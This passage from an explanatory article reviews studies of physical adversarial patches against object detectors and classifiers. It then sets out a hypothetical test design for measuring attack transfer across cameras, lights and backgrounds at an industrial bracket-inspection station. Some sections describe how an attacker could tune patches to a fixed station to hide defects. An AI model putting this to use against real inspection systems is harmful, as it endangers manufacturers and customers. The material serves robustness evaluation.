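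The largest discrepancy came from the coloured lamp. In one real scene under coloured light, the detector's mAP with the patch present was 0.40. The team then imitated that light digitally, using a small network trained on 23 photographs to choose the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would best reproduce the scene. In the imitation, mAP was only 0.14, so the simulation made the patch look far more harmful than it was. The paper's "up to 64%" is the gap between these two values as a share of the first.

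Such edits can't fully imitate a lamp, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a patch has blue areas that reflect 10% of red and green light and 80% of blue, next to black areas that reflect 10% of all three. Under white light, they differ by 70 percentage points in the blue channel. A red lamp that gives off only a tenth as much blue light reduces the difference to 7 points, and the pattern nearly disappears. A digital hue shift can instead turn the blue areas red, which moves the full 70-point difference to the red channel. An attacker who includes only hue shifts in EOT therefore optimizes the patch for a change that no lamp produces.

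The hue that weakens a patch most also depends on the patch or the detector. The global patch failed at hues between about 200° and 300°, while the local patch was weakest below 30° and above 300°. These ranges hardly overlap, although Schack and colleagues describe the two results as very similar.

### What printing and photographing do to a patch

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an attack remains after printing. They made patches for five objects small enough for a laboratory (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) and printed them on a printer costing about $35,000. The same camera took the photographs used to design and test the patches. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the five objects.

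| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches lowered detection confidence only about a fifth to a quarter as much as the digital ones, although the digital patches weren't strong to begin with. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches prevented detection in two of the ten object-detector pairs, and the printed patches in none.

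Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to colour errors and camera noise. They report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. Little can be inferred from that figure about the size of the colour error, because a pixel counts as different even if it changes by one grey level. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78% of pixels differed between consecutive images. Ordinary sensor noise could easily cause this, since the noise of 1.8 grey levels in the earlier camera example would change roughly 85% of pixels between two photographs. Because such noise largely cancels out over many pixels, colour errors that affect whole areas of a patch are probably the bigger problem.

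These comparisons used a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera, but measured only pixel differences. They don't show whether a patch designed through one camera would work through another. Wei and colleagues had tested that more directly with their six cameras.

Biton and colleagues' PAPLA method avoids the printing problem by designing patches with a projector. The projector casts a pattern on the object, the camera photographs it, and the software improves the pattern and projects it again. With a single lens, this lowered YOLOv3's confidence to 0 for the stop sign, 0.16 for the car, 0.26 for the plant and 0.15 for the cup. Printed patches in the same comparison left it between 0.65 and 1.00. Some of the advantage may come from the projector's light, which also spilled onto the surroundings and changed the image much more than a sticker did.

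The projected patches were less effective when they had to work through both lenses of the stereo camera. Confidence, taken as the higher of the two scores, was 0.59 for the car and 0.53 for the cup. Even the small difference in viewpoint between the lenses may be enough to weaken a pattern tuned this closely to its setup.

Biton and colleagues also ran PAPLA under 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and camera angle. The attack reduced confidence by a median of 12.7% at 100 lux of room light and 8.9% at 400 lux, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the attack is robust to lighting. However, they computed a new pattern under each combination, so the experiment shows that an attacker can adapt to different light but does not show that a finished pattern survives a change of light.

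Printing may not always weaken a patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and limited the attack to colours their printer could reproduce. The patches were meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. In simulation, they worked better than patches using a standard set of digital colours on three of six conventional models that label every pixel, but worse on some other models. In a physical test, the team detected no effect from the printed patches. That test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so it can't show whether the simulation's prediction of 12.1% was wrong.

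### AdvScene: one patch seen from thousands of positions

Photographing a patch from every relevant position takes a long time, while pasting it into images can give misleading results. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose a compromise. Software builds a 3D model of a real scene from ordinary photographs, representing it as a cloud of small coloured blobs. The attacker computes a patch for one view, and the software attaches it to the object's surface in the model. The software can then generate images of the patch from any camera position.

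To check the method, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 305 times. They compared the attack's success in these photographs with its success in AdvScene images from the same positions. They also compared it with the attack's success in images made by distorting a flat copy of the patch to fit each view and pasting it onto the scene, as many EOT tests do. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer.

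| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs (%) | AdvScene (%) | Pasted patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
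| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The results for the pasted and real patches differed most clearly in close side views, where the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of images and the real one almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a steep viewing angle changes how a real patch looks, but not a pasted one. At 1 to 3 metres, however, the real patch worked best in side views. The groups of images may contain different mixtures of objects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of angle.

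AdvScene's reported 99.3% agreement with the photographs is one minus the difference between the two overall success rates. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that figure, so it does not show the overestimates of 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres. The pasted patch scores 93.5% on the same measure even though it is off by 60 points in one group. The individual rows are a better guide, and they support using AdvScene at distances up to 3 metres.

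Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 images of each scene. Success was usually highest near the view used to design the patch and fell as the camera moved away. Without EOT, patches hardly worked from other positions, and simulating rotations of up to 5 degrees helped only a little. Patches designed with rotations of up to 20 degrees and larger changes of scale worked over a much wider range, but extending the rotations to 30 degrees did not consistently help further.

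Most of this improvement came from simulating changes in geometry. Patches prepared only for blur or reduced image quality remained nearly useless from other positions. However, the test images varied mainly in viewpoint, distance and framing. AdvScene didn't test changes in lighting or shadows, so the results can't show whether simulating different lamps would help an attacker.

### Changing the background or only moving the patch

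None of the results described so far isolates the effect of the background. Schack and colleagues moved the global patch around an otherwise unchanged scene. In a digital version of this test, the patch stopped affecting the tennis racket when it was about 400 pixels away. The moving camera in *AdvScene* changes which surroundings are visible, but also the view of the object and the patch.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In simulation, strips on three sides were the most effective, lowering the detector's score for the car by up to 85.5%. In print, the roof patch worked better than the strips, which Woo and Lee attribute to it being more consistently visible. Adding simulated weather to the design process didn't necessarily help. In a factory,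 the strips would correspond to a pattern on the fixture. But the experiment puts the attack in the background and doesn't test whether a patch still works when the background changes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) separates a patch's position from its appearance, but that doesn't isolate the effect of its surroundings either.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a printed patch, photographed with a phone, fooled a detector against different backgrounds, but it doesn't give a success rate for each background. The patch became less effective in brighter light and at greater distances. As the distance increased from close range to 9 metres, the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85%.

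In the other experiment, from *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang computed a patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and put it on another object of the same kind in a different scene. The success rate fell almost to what it was without a patch. They conclude that the attack depends strongly on the scene, but the object changed along with the background. A patch tuned to the cover of one book might fail on another book even on the same table.

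Each patch was also computed from a single view of a single scene, with simulated changes of angle and light but no other objects or backgrounds. The thermal patches described earlier were tuned on many images, and some of them worked almost as well on other datasets. An attacker can also vary the background in EOT, as Athalye and colleagues did by placing simulated 3D objects against random plain colours. The poor result in *AdvScene* therefore applies to patches made for one scene, not to every patch placed against a new background.

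To isolate the effect of the background, a researcher would have to leave the part, patch, lamp and camera in place and change only the tray or fixture. Even then, a white tray would reflect more light onto a shiny part than a black tray would, so the part itself could look different.

### Why an inspection station is easier to imitate

An inspection station removes much of the variation in these experiments. A clamp may hold each part within a degree or two of the same angle, well inside the 20 to 40 degrees over which the global patch still worked. Engineers normally set the exposure to keep the important surfaces from saturating, the condition that made the patch fail in bright light. Lamps still age and batches still differ, but an attacker has to prepare for a much narrower range of views than on a street. In the three-pixel example, the attacker can use a pattern closer to (−4, +4,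 −4) and keep more of its strength.

A fixed setup also makes it practical to measure colour errors instead of guessing them. In *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, the attacker prints a board of known colours, photographs it with the camera under the real lighting, and trains a small network to predict how each digital colour will look. One board could be enough for a station whose lamp and camera never change. Someone who could set up a projector at the station, or at a close copy of it, could also use a method like PAPLA.

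Shiny parts are an exception to this advantage, because even a slight tilt moves their highlights, and a glossy sticker would add its own. *Breaking the Illusion* used patches printed on plain paper, so their 40-degree tolerance may not apply to glossy ones.

A printed patch can lose fine detail even when it is close to the camera. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many printed dots fit across one image pixel by multiplying the number of dots across the patch by the width each pixel covers, then dividing by the width of the patch. Their patch in aerial images has 256 dots across 2 metres, and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, which gives about 7 dots per pixel. A sticker with 256 dots across 20 millimetres, seen by an inspection camera whose pixels each cover 0.1 millimetres, gives only 1.3. But if the software shrinks the image from 2,048 to 256 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.8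 millimetres and the figure rises to about 10. The model would then receive less of the pattern's detail than in the aerial images, and the attacker would have to use coarser shapes.

Putting a patch on the fixture would appeal to an attacker because a single print could affect every part that passes. But printed strips around cars gave weaker results, and the global patch lost its effect at a distance, which suggests that the pattern would have to be close to the defect. PatchCore scores each region separately, so a pattern on the fixture may do little to hide a scratch elsewhere in the image. It could also cause false alarms if it wasn't there when engineers photographed the good parts.

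An operator could make the station harder for an attacker to imitate by taking a second photograph under a lamp of a different colour. In *Breaking the Illusion*, the global patch failed at some hues, while the detector worked about equally well at every hue without a patch. The inspection model would need training images taken under both lamps. An attacker who knew about the extra lamp could include it in EOT, but a patch that had to work in both photographs would probably be weaker in each.

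## How to design a test across several imaging setups

No study described so far photographs the same factory parts with different cameras, lamps and backgrounds and then measures how well an attack carries over from each combination to the others. The alpha-channel study claims such transfer but doesn't identify its cameras. The example below describes a test that could support such a claim. Its parts, setups and results are invented, except where the text names a published study.

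### Twelve setups and 132 transfers

A team wants to know whether attacks on a model that inspects machined brackets also work at other stations. It photographs every bracket with two cameras, on a black tray and a white tray, and under three lights: a ring around the lens, a bar at the side, and a dome that lights the part evenly from all directions. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 imaging setups. The team tunes one attack on each setup and tests it on all 12. The results fill a transfer matrix with a row for each source setup, where the attack was tuned, and a column for each target setup, where it was tested. In 12 of the 144 cells, the source and target are the same. The other 132 cells divide as follows.

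| What changes | Cells for each source | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | 2 | 24 |
| Camera only | 1 | 12 |
| Background only | 1 | 12 |
| Light and camera | 2 | 24 |
| Light and background | 2 | 24 |
| Camera and background | 1 | 12 |
| All three | 2 | 24 |

The 48 cells with a single change come first because only they show which change caused a loss. If an attack's success falls from 90% to 25% when the light and the camera both change, either could be responsible. The single-change results can also be used to predict the other 84 cells. If a new light alone leaves two thirds of the original success and a new camera alone leaves three quarters, the two together should leave half, or 45%, provided the losses are independent. A measured 25% would then mean the combination weakens the attack more than the separate losses predict, perhaps because the second camera removes noise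 from the shadows that the bar light casts.

ISO (2025) recommends the same order in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks. Testers should examine each change in conditions separately whenever possible, then test meaningful combinations. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, but ISO lists it as under development, so its requirements may still change. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) follow a similar principle with everyday photographs in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. To test whether an attack on one image-cleaning filter also defeats another, they change the filter and keep the classifier behind it fixed.

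The draft standard also describes "minimal pairs", two data points that differ only in the property under test. Two photographs of one bracket under different lights should form such a pair. To compare cameras, the team has to swap them on one mount or use a half-silvered mirror that gives both the same view, because two cameras can't stand in the same place. Automatic exposure would brighten the bracket on the black tray, so changing the background would also change the exposure. The team therefore fixes the exposure for each combination of camera and light. It also shuffles the order of the setups, because lamps warm up and brackets pick up new scratches from handling. M²AD, the dataset by Cao and colleagues, could supply images for the lighting comparisons but not the camera comparisons, because a single camera took them all.

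### Three experiments on the same brackets

An attack can carry over in three different senses, and each needs its own matrix.

| Experiment | What changes | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digital pattern, new photographs | The images | Whether the model reacts to the pattern in the same way under other conditions | Whether the pattern would get through another camera |
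| Same physical pattern, photographed again | The images and how the pattern appears in them | Whether the whole attack works, from print to decision | Which step weakened it |
| Victim model trained on another setup | The model, then the images as well | How much an attacker loses without images from the victim's station | Whether a printed pattern would work |

In the digital experiment, the team tunes one universal perturbation on the source setup and adds it to photographs from the target setup. The brackets have to sit on the same pixels in both, because a shift of a few pixels could by itself weaken the pattern's effect. Software can line up the photographs using marks on the tray, but if the viewpoint differs, this works well only for flat parts. Lining up an image blurs it slightly, so the team adds the pattern afterwards and checks the model's accuracy on the lined-up images without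 the pattern. The pattern never passes through the second lens or its image processing, so a successful digital attack doesn't show whether a sticker would work.

For the physical experiment, the team photographs the same printed sticker in all 12 setups, because a fresh print for each setup would add differences between prints. In each setup, the team also photographs every bracket without a sticker and with a random-pattern sticker of the same size and similar colours. The random-pattern sticker shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the surface. With 200 defective brackets, that makes 200 × 12 × 3 = 7,200 photographs. If the attack fails in a cell, the team can paste a digital copy of the sticker into the target photographs. If the digital copy works and the printed sticker doesn't, the pattern probably lost its effect in printing or in the camera.

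The third experiment requires a separate model for each setup, all with the same architecture and trained on the same brackets by the same procedure. The source setup's model is the surrogate. The team first attacks the target setup's model using photographs from the source setup, so that only the model changes. It then repeats the attack using photographs from the target setup, which is the situation a real attacker would face.

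Two models trained on identical images can still differ. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Their estimates of which attacks would transfer agreed 82% of the time for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class and 80% for other attacks. The team should therefore train at least three models for each setup, 36 in all, and also measure transfer between models from the same setup as a baseline. Lower transfer between setups can be attributed to the camera, lighting or background only if it falls below that baseline.

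### Which brackets and setups the attacker may use

The team divides the brackets into four groups: one to train the models, one to set the decision threshold, one to tune the attack and one to test it. All photographs of a bracket stay in the same group. Otherwise the team could tune the attack on a scratch under the ring light and test it on the same scratch under the bar light. If a worn mould leaves the same flaw in a whole batch, the batch should stay in one group too. ISO's draft calls for test data that are independent of the training data as far as is practical, but it doesn't discuss a separate set for tuning an attack.

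The target setups also need to be kept out of tuning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give the attacker full access to the surrogate but no gradients, queries or other feedback from the target. In the bracket test, the team therefore chooses the number of steps, the perturbation size and the final pattern using only the source setup. If it made 20 patterns and reported the one that worked best under the bar light, it would have used the bar light for tuning.

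An attacker may also tune one pattern on several setups at once to make it more robust. The team can imitate this by tuning a pattern on all six setups that use the first camera and testing it on the six that use the second. Both sets have the same lights and trays, so only the camera changes.

### Scoring one cell

For example, one cell of the test grid might take an attack made with images shot under a ring light and test it on images shot under a bar light, with the same camera, tray and model. In this example, the model finds 180 of 200 defective test brackets before the attack, but misses 108 of those 180 when the attack pattern is added.

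| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before the attack | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Raw miss rate under attack | (20 + 108) / 200 | 64% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 108 / 180 | 60% |
| Success of random noise of equal size | 27 / 180 | 15% |
| Share of source ASR retained | 60% / 90% | 67% |

The raw miss rate of 64% is close to the ASR of 60% here, but it includes the model's ordinary mistakes, as in the earlier example of a changed lamp. If the model at another setup missed 100 of the 200 brackets before any attack and the pattern hid 28 more, the raw miss rate would still be 64%, but the ASR would be only 28%.

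Published definitions don't always exclude these mistakes. The formula in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues counts every attacked image that the model gets wrong, which gives 64% if the test includes all 200 brackets. The passage on adversarial attacks in ISO's draft also proposes the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. Another method in the draft measures the drop in performance, here from 90% of defects found to 36%, or 54 points. This removes the ordinary mistakes but doesn't distinguish the effect of a computed pattern from that of noise.

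Comparing the attack with random noise matters because some defects are so faint that any disturbance hides them. In the example, random changes of the same size hide 15% of the detected defects, so the attack's advantage over noise is 45 percentage points. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) shows why this comparison is needed, using attacks on the confidence scores of models that answer questions about images. A universal perturbation lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 more than random noise of equal strength, a difference that could mostly be chance. In the same tests, perturbations computed for each image lowered one of the confidence scores by 0.41 to 0.71.

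Fine random noise can bias the comparison because it largely disappears when the software shrinks the image, making a blotchy attack look more effective for reasons unrelated to the model. A mirrored copy of the attack pattern is a stricter control because it is exactly as strong and as coarse as the original, while most of its changes fall in the wrong places.

With 180 brackets, the ASR has an approximate 95% interval of

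0.60 ± 1.96 · √(0.60 × 0.40 / 180) = 0.60 ± 0.07

or 53% to 67%. The interval for the noise is 10% to 20%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between them.

### What the attack retains

The same pattern had an ASR of 90% under the ring light, so it retained two thirds of its success. That fraction somewhat overstates how well the attack carries over, because noise alone accounts for some of the success in both setups. If noise hides 5% of the detected defects under the ring light, the attack's advantage over noise falls from 85 percentage points to 45, so the attack retains only 53% of that advantage.

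Other cells help explain the loss. The table shows ASR (%) for the part of the matrix where only the light changes and the camera and tray stay the same.

| Tuned under | Tested under ring | Tested under bar | Tested under dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| Bar | 45 | 72 | 50 |
| Dome | 71 | 52 | 91 |

Each row shows how well attacks from one setup work elsewhere, and each column shows how vulnerable one setup is. A pattern tuned under the ring light hides 90% of the defects there but 60% under the bar light. Most of this drop occurs because defects are harder to hide under the bar light, where even a pattern tuned for that light hides only 72%. The ring-light pattern therefore achieves 83% of what the attacker could have managed with bar-light images. In the opposite direction, a pattern tuned under the bar light hides 45% of the defects under the ring light, half of what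 a pattern tuned there achieves. Averaging the two directions would obscure this difference.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a similar ratio for transfer between models, dividing the success rate of the transferred attack by that of an attack computed directly on the target. The ratio depends heavily on how good the direct attack is. On a hardened ResNet-50, perturbations from another hardened model succeeded 6.8% of the time with PGD and 8.8% with OPS, a method designed for transfer. Direct attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time with PGD and 13.4% with OPS, so the ratios are 21% and 66%, although the two transferred attacks did almost equally well. The bracket team should therefore use the strongest direct attack it can find for every ratio in a column.

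Some studies, such as *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021), count only images that fooled the surrogate. This suits an attacker who checks each perturbed image on their own model and discards the failures. An attacker who puts one pattern on every bracket can't do that, so the plain ASR fits the bracket test better.

### How large a perturbation to allow

A mistake in the perturbation size can make almost any attack appear to transfer. Lindqvist ran PGD on everyday photographs with a perturbation limit of 8, which is small for networks whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. One of the networks, InceptionV3, uses values from −1 to 1, so the same limit let the attack replace the whole picture with noise. These images fooled two other networks 100% of the time. When the limit was converted to InceptionV3's scale, the rates fell to 19% and 14%. The bracket team can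 catch such errors by measuring the largest pixel change in the saved files and looking at some of the images.

Even when the perturbation limit is set correctly, its size can strongly affect the result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked ordinary image classifiers with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The best method's average success rate on the other three networks was 71.9% at a limit of 16 grey levels, but 14.3% at 4 levels. They argue that high rates at 16 levels may come from damage to the image rather than a weakness the models share, and they recommend 4 levels as the main test.

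The bracket team's results suggest that damage isn't the whole explanation. Plain PGD, with the same 16-level limit and the same surrogate, fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time, so changes of that size don't automatically fool them. A smaller limit also weakens attacks that exploit a real shared weakness. The team would learn more by testing limits of 2, 4 and 8 levels, each with its own noise control, and checking whether the gap in success rate between attack and noise persists.

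Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, avoid a fixed limit altogether. They keep the direction of the transferred perturbation and increase its strength until it fools the target. They then compare the average strength required, d_transfer, with two alternatives: an attack computed directly on the target (d_direct) and one that only queries it (d_query). Their score is

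T = (d_transfer − d_query) / (d_direct − d_query)

If a direct attack needs a change of 1 grey level, a query attack 9 and the transferred attack 5, T is 0.5. If the transferred attack needs 11 levels, T is −0.25, and the attacker would have done better with queries. For the brackets, this method would also measure how close each defect that was still detected came to passing inspection.

### Which surrogates to train

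The choice of surrogate can affect the results more than any change the team makes to the lighting. Maho and colleagues tested 48 models against one another on 100 everyday photographs. An attacker who picked a surrogate at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than with a query attack, and the best single surrogate for a target scored below 0.5 on average. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a hardened Swin-B network instead of the ordinary ResNet-50, average success at 16 levels rose from 6.2% to 78.5%.

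The evidence is mixed on whether a hardened surrogate is always the worst case. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used nine attacks to transfer perturbations from each of ten hardened models of varying strength to other hardened models. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. These findings don't contradict the Swin-B result, which concerns ordinary targets, not hardened ones.

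Testing with a surrogate that copies the victim's architecture can also miss the strongest attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that surrogates whose training stopped early produced stronger transfer attacks than earlier methods. It concludes that tests using a surrogate with the same architecture and training procedure as the victim give highly misleading estimates of robustness. The bracket team can save an early version of each model during training and use it as an extra surrogate with almost no extra work.

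Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no organisation can test every possible surrogate. They recommend testing at least three, including one similar to the victim and one dissimilar. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same set of images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest a score of about 0.55 or more for the similar surrogate and 0.35 or less for the dissimilar one. They also mention a variant from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) that compares only layers at similar depths.

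Cox and Bunzel don't test their proposal experimentally, and the limits reflect the range of scores between common network designs. Twelve bracket models with the same architecture could easily all score above 0.55. The team would then need to add other architectures and compute the scores on bracket photographs from both setups. For the main comparison between setups, the surrogate and victim models should still share one architecture, so that a change of design doesn't hide the effect of the images. The DUMB testbed was built to avoid this problem.

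### Thresholds and false alarms

Before running any attack, the team sets the model's decision threshold on unperturbed photographs of the brackets reserved for this purpose. Under the ring light, it chooses a threshold of 0.50, which rejects 2% of good brackets. Under the bar light, good brackets also score higher, and the same threshold rejects 20% of them. An engineer who installed the model there would probably raise the threshold, say to 0.65, to bring the rejection rate back to 2%. The table shows how raising the threshold affects the results for 200 defective and 500 good brackets.

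| Under the bar light | Original threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good brackets rejected before the attack | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Defects found before the attack | 190 of 200 (95%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Found defects that the attack hides | 57 of 190 (30%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |

The ASR doubles with the same model, photographs and pattern because the threshold changes. For example, a scratch whose score the attack lowers from 0.80 to 0.60 passes only at the higher threshold. The results should include both columns. The first describes a station where someone changed the lamp but not the software, and the second describes a station that engineers set up properly. The team should not recalibrate on attacked images, because operators of a real station wouldn't know which images had been attacked.

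An attacker who adds a fixed pattern to every image also changes the images of good brackets. Before the attack, the model accepts 490 of the 500 good brackets at the recalibrated threshold. If the pattern causes it to reject 49 of those 490, the false-alarm ASR is 10%, and the share of all good brackets rejected rises from 2% to almost 12%. An operator might notice this increase long before a customer finds a cracked bracket, so the team reports false alarms separately from missed defects. Someone who wanted to stop production could design a pattern specifically to cause false alarms, and that attack would need a separate matrix.

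ISO's draft requires a different kind of threshold, the largest loss of performance the organisation will accept. Testers have to set and justify it before the assessment. For example, the bracket team might decide that no attack may hide more than 20% of the defects a model would otherwise find. A limit chosen after seeing the matrix would be too easy to pass.

### Repeated photographs and the worst setup

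The interval of 53% to 67% assumes 180 different brackets. If the team had photographed 60 brackets three times each, it would also have 180 images, but an attack that hides a scratch in one photograph will often hide it in the next. With m photographs of each bracket and a correlation ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With three photographs per bracket and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2 and the interval widens to 50–70%. If the three results always agreed, the interval would be 48–72%, the same as for 60 photographs. The team can avoid estimating ρ by resampling. It draws whole brackets at random, with all their photographs, recalculates the ASR, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The same method works for the retained share if each draw uses the same brackets under both lights.

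A fair comparison between setups uses only defects that the model finds in all of them, which shrinks the sample. Wang, Zheng and colleagues apply the same rule to the systems they compare. If 120 of the 200 brackets qualify in all 12 setups, the interval around an ASR of 60% widens to about 9 points either way. The common set also leaves out many of the fainter defects, so the team should use it only to compare setups, and use all the defects detected in a setup to estimate the risk there.

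An average over the matrix can hide a station that is easy to attack. In the excerpt for the three lights, the six transfers average 59% ASR, but the transfer from ring to dome reaches 78%. ISO's draft requires testers to judge each part of the intended conditions against its own threshold, so a good result under the bar light couldn't make up for a bad one under the dome. A plain average also gives every setup the same weight, even if one station inspects most of the brackets.

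The highest of many results is usually somewhat too high, because picking the highest favors results that random error has raised. If all 132 transfers had a true ASR of 60% and their errors were independent, the highest measured value would typically be about 69%. The team can check the worst cell by repeating that test with brackets it hasn't used before.
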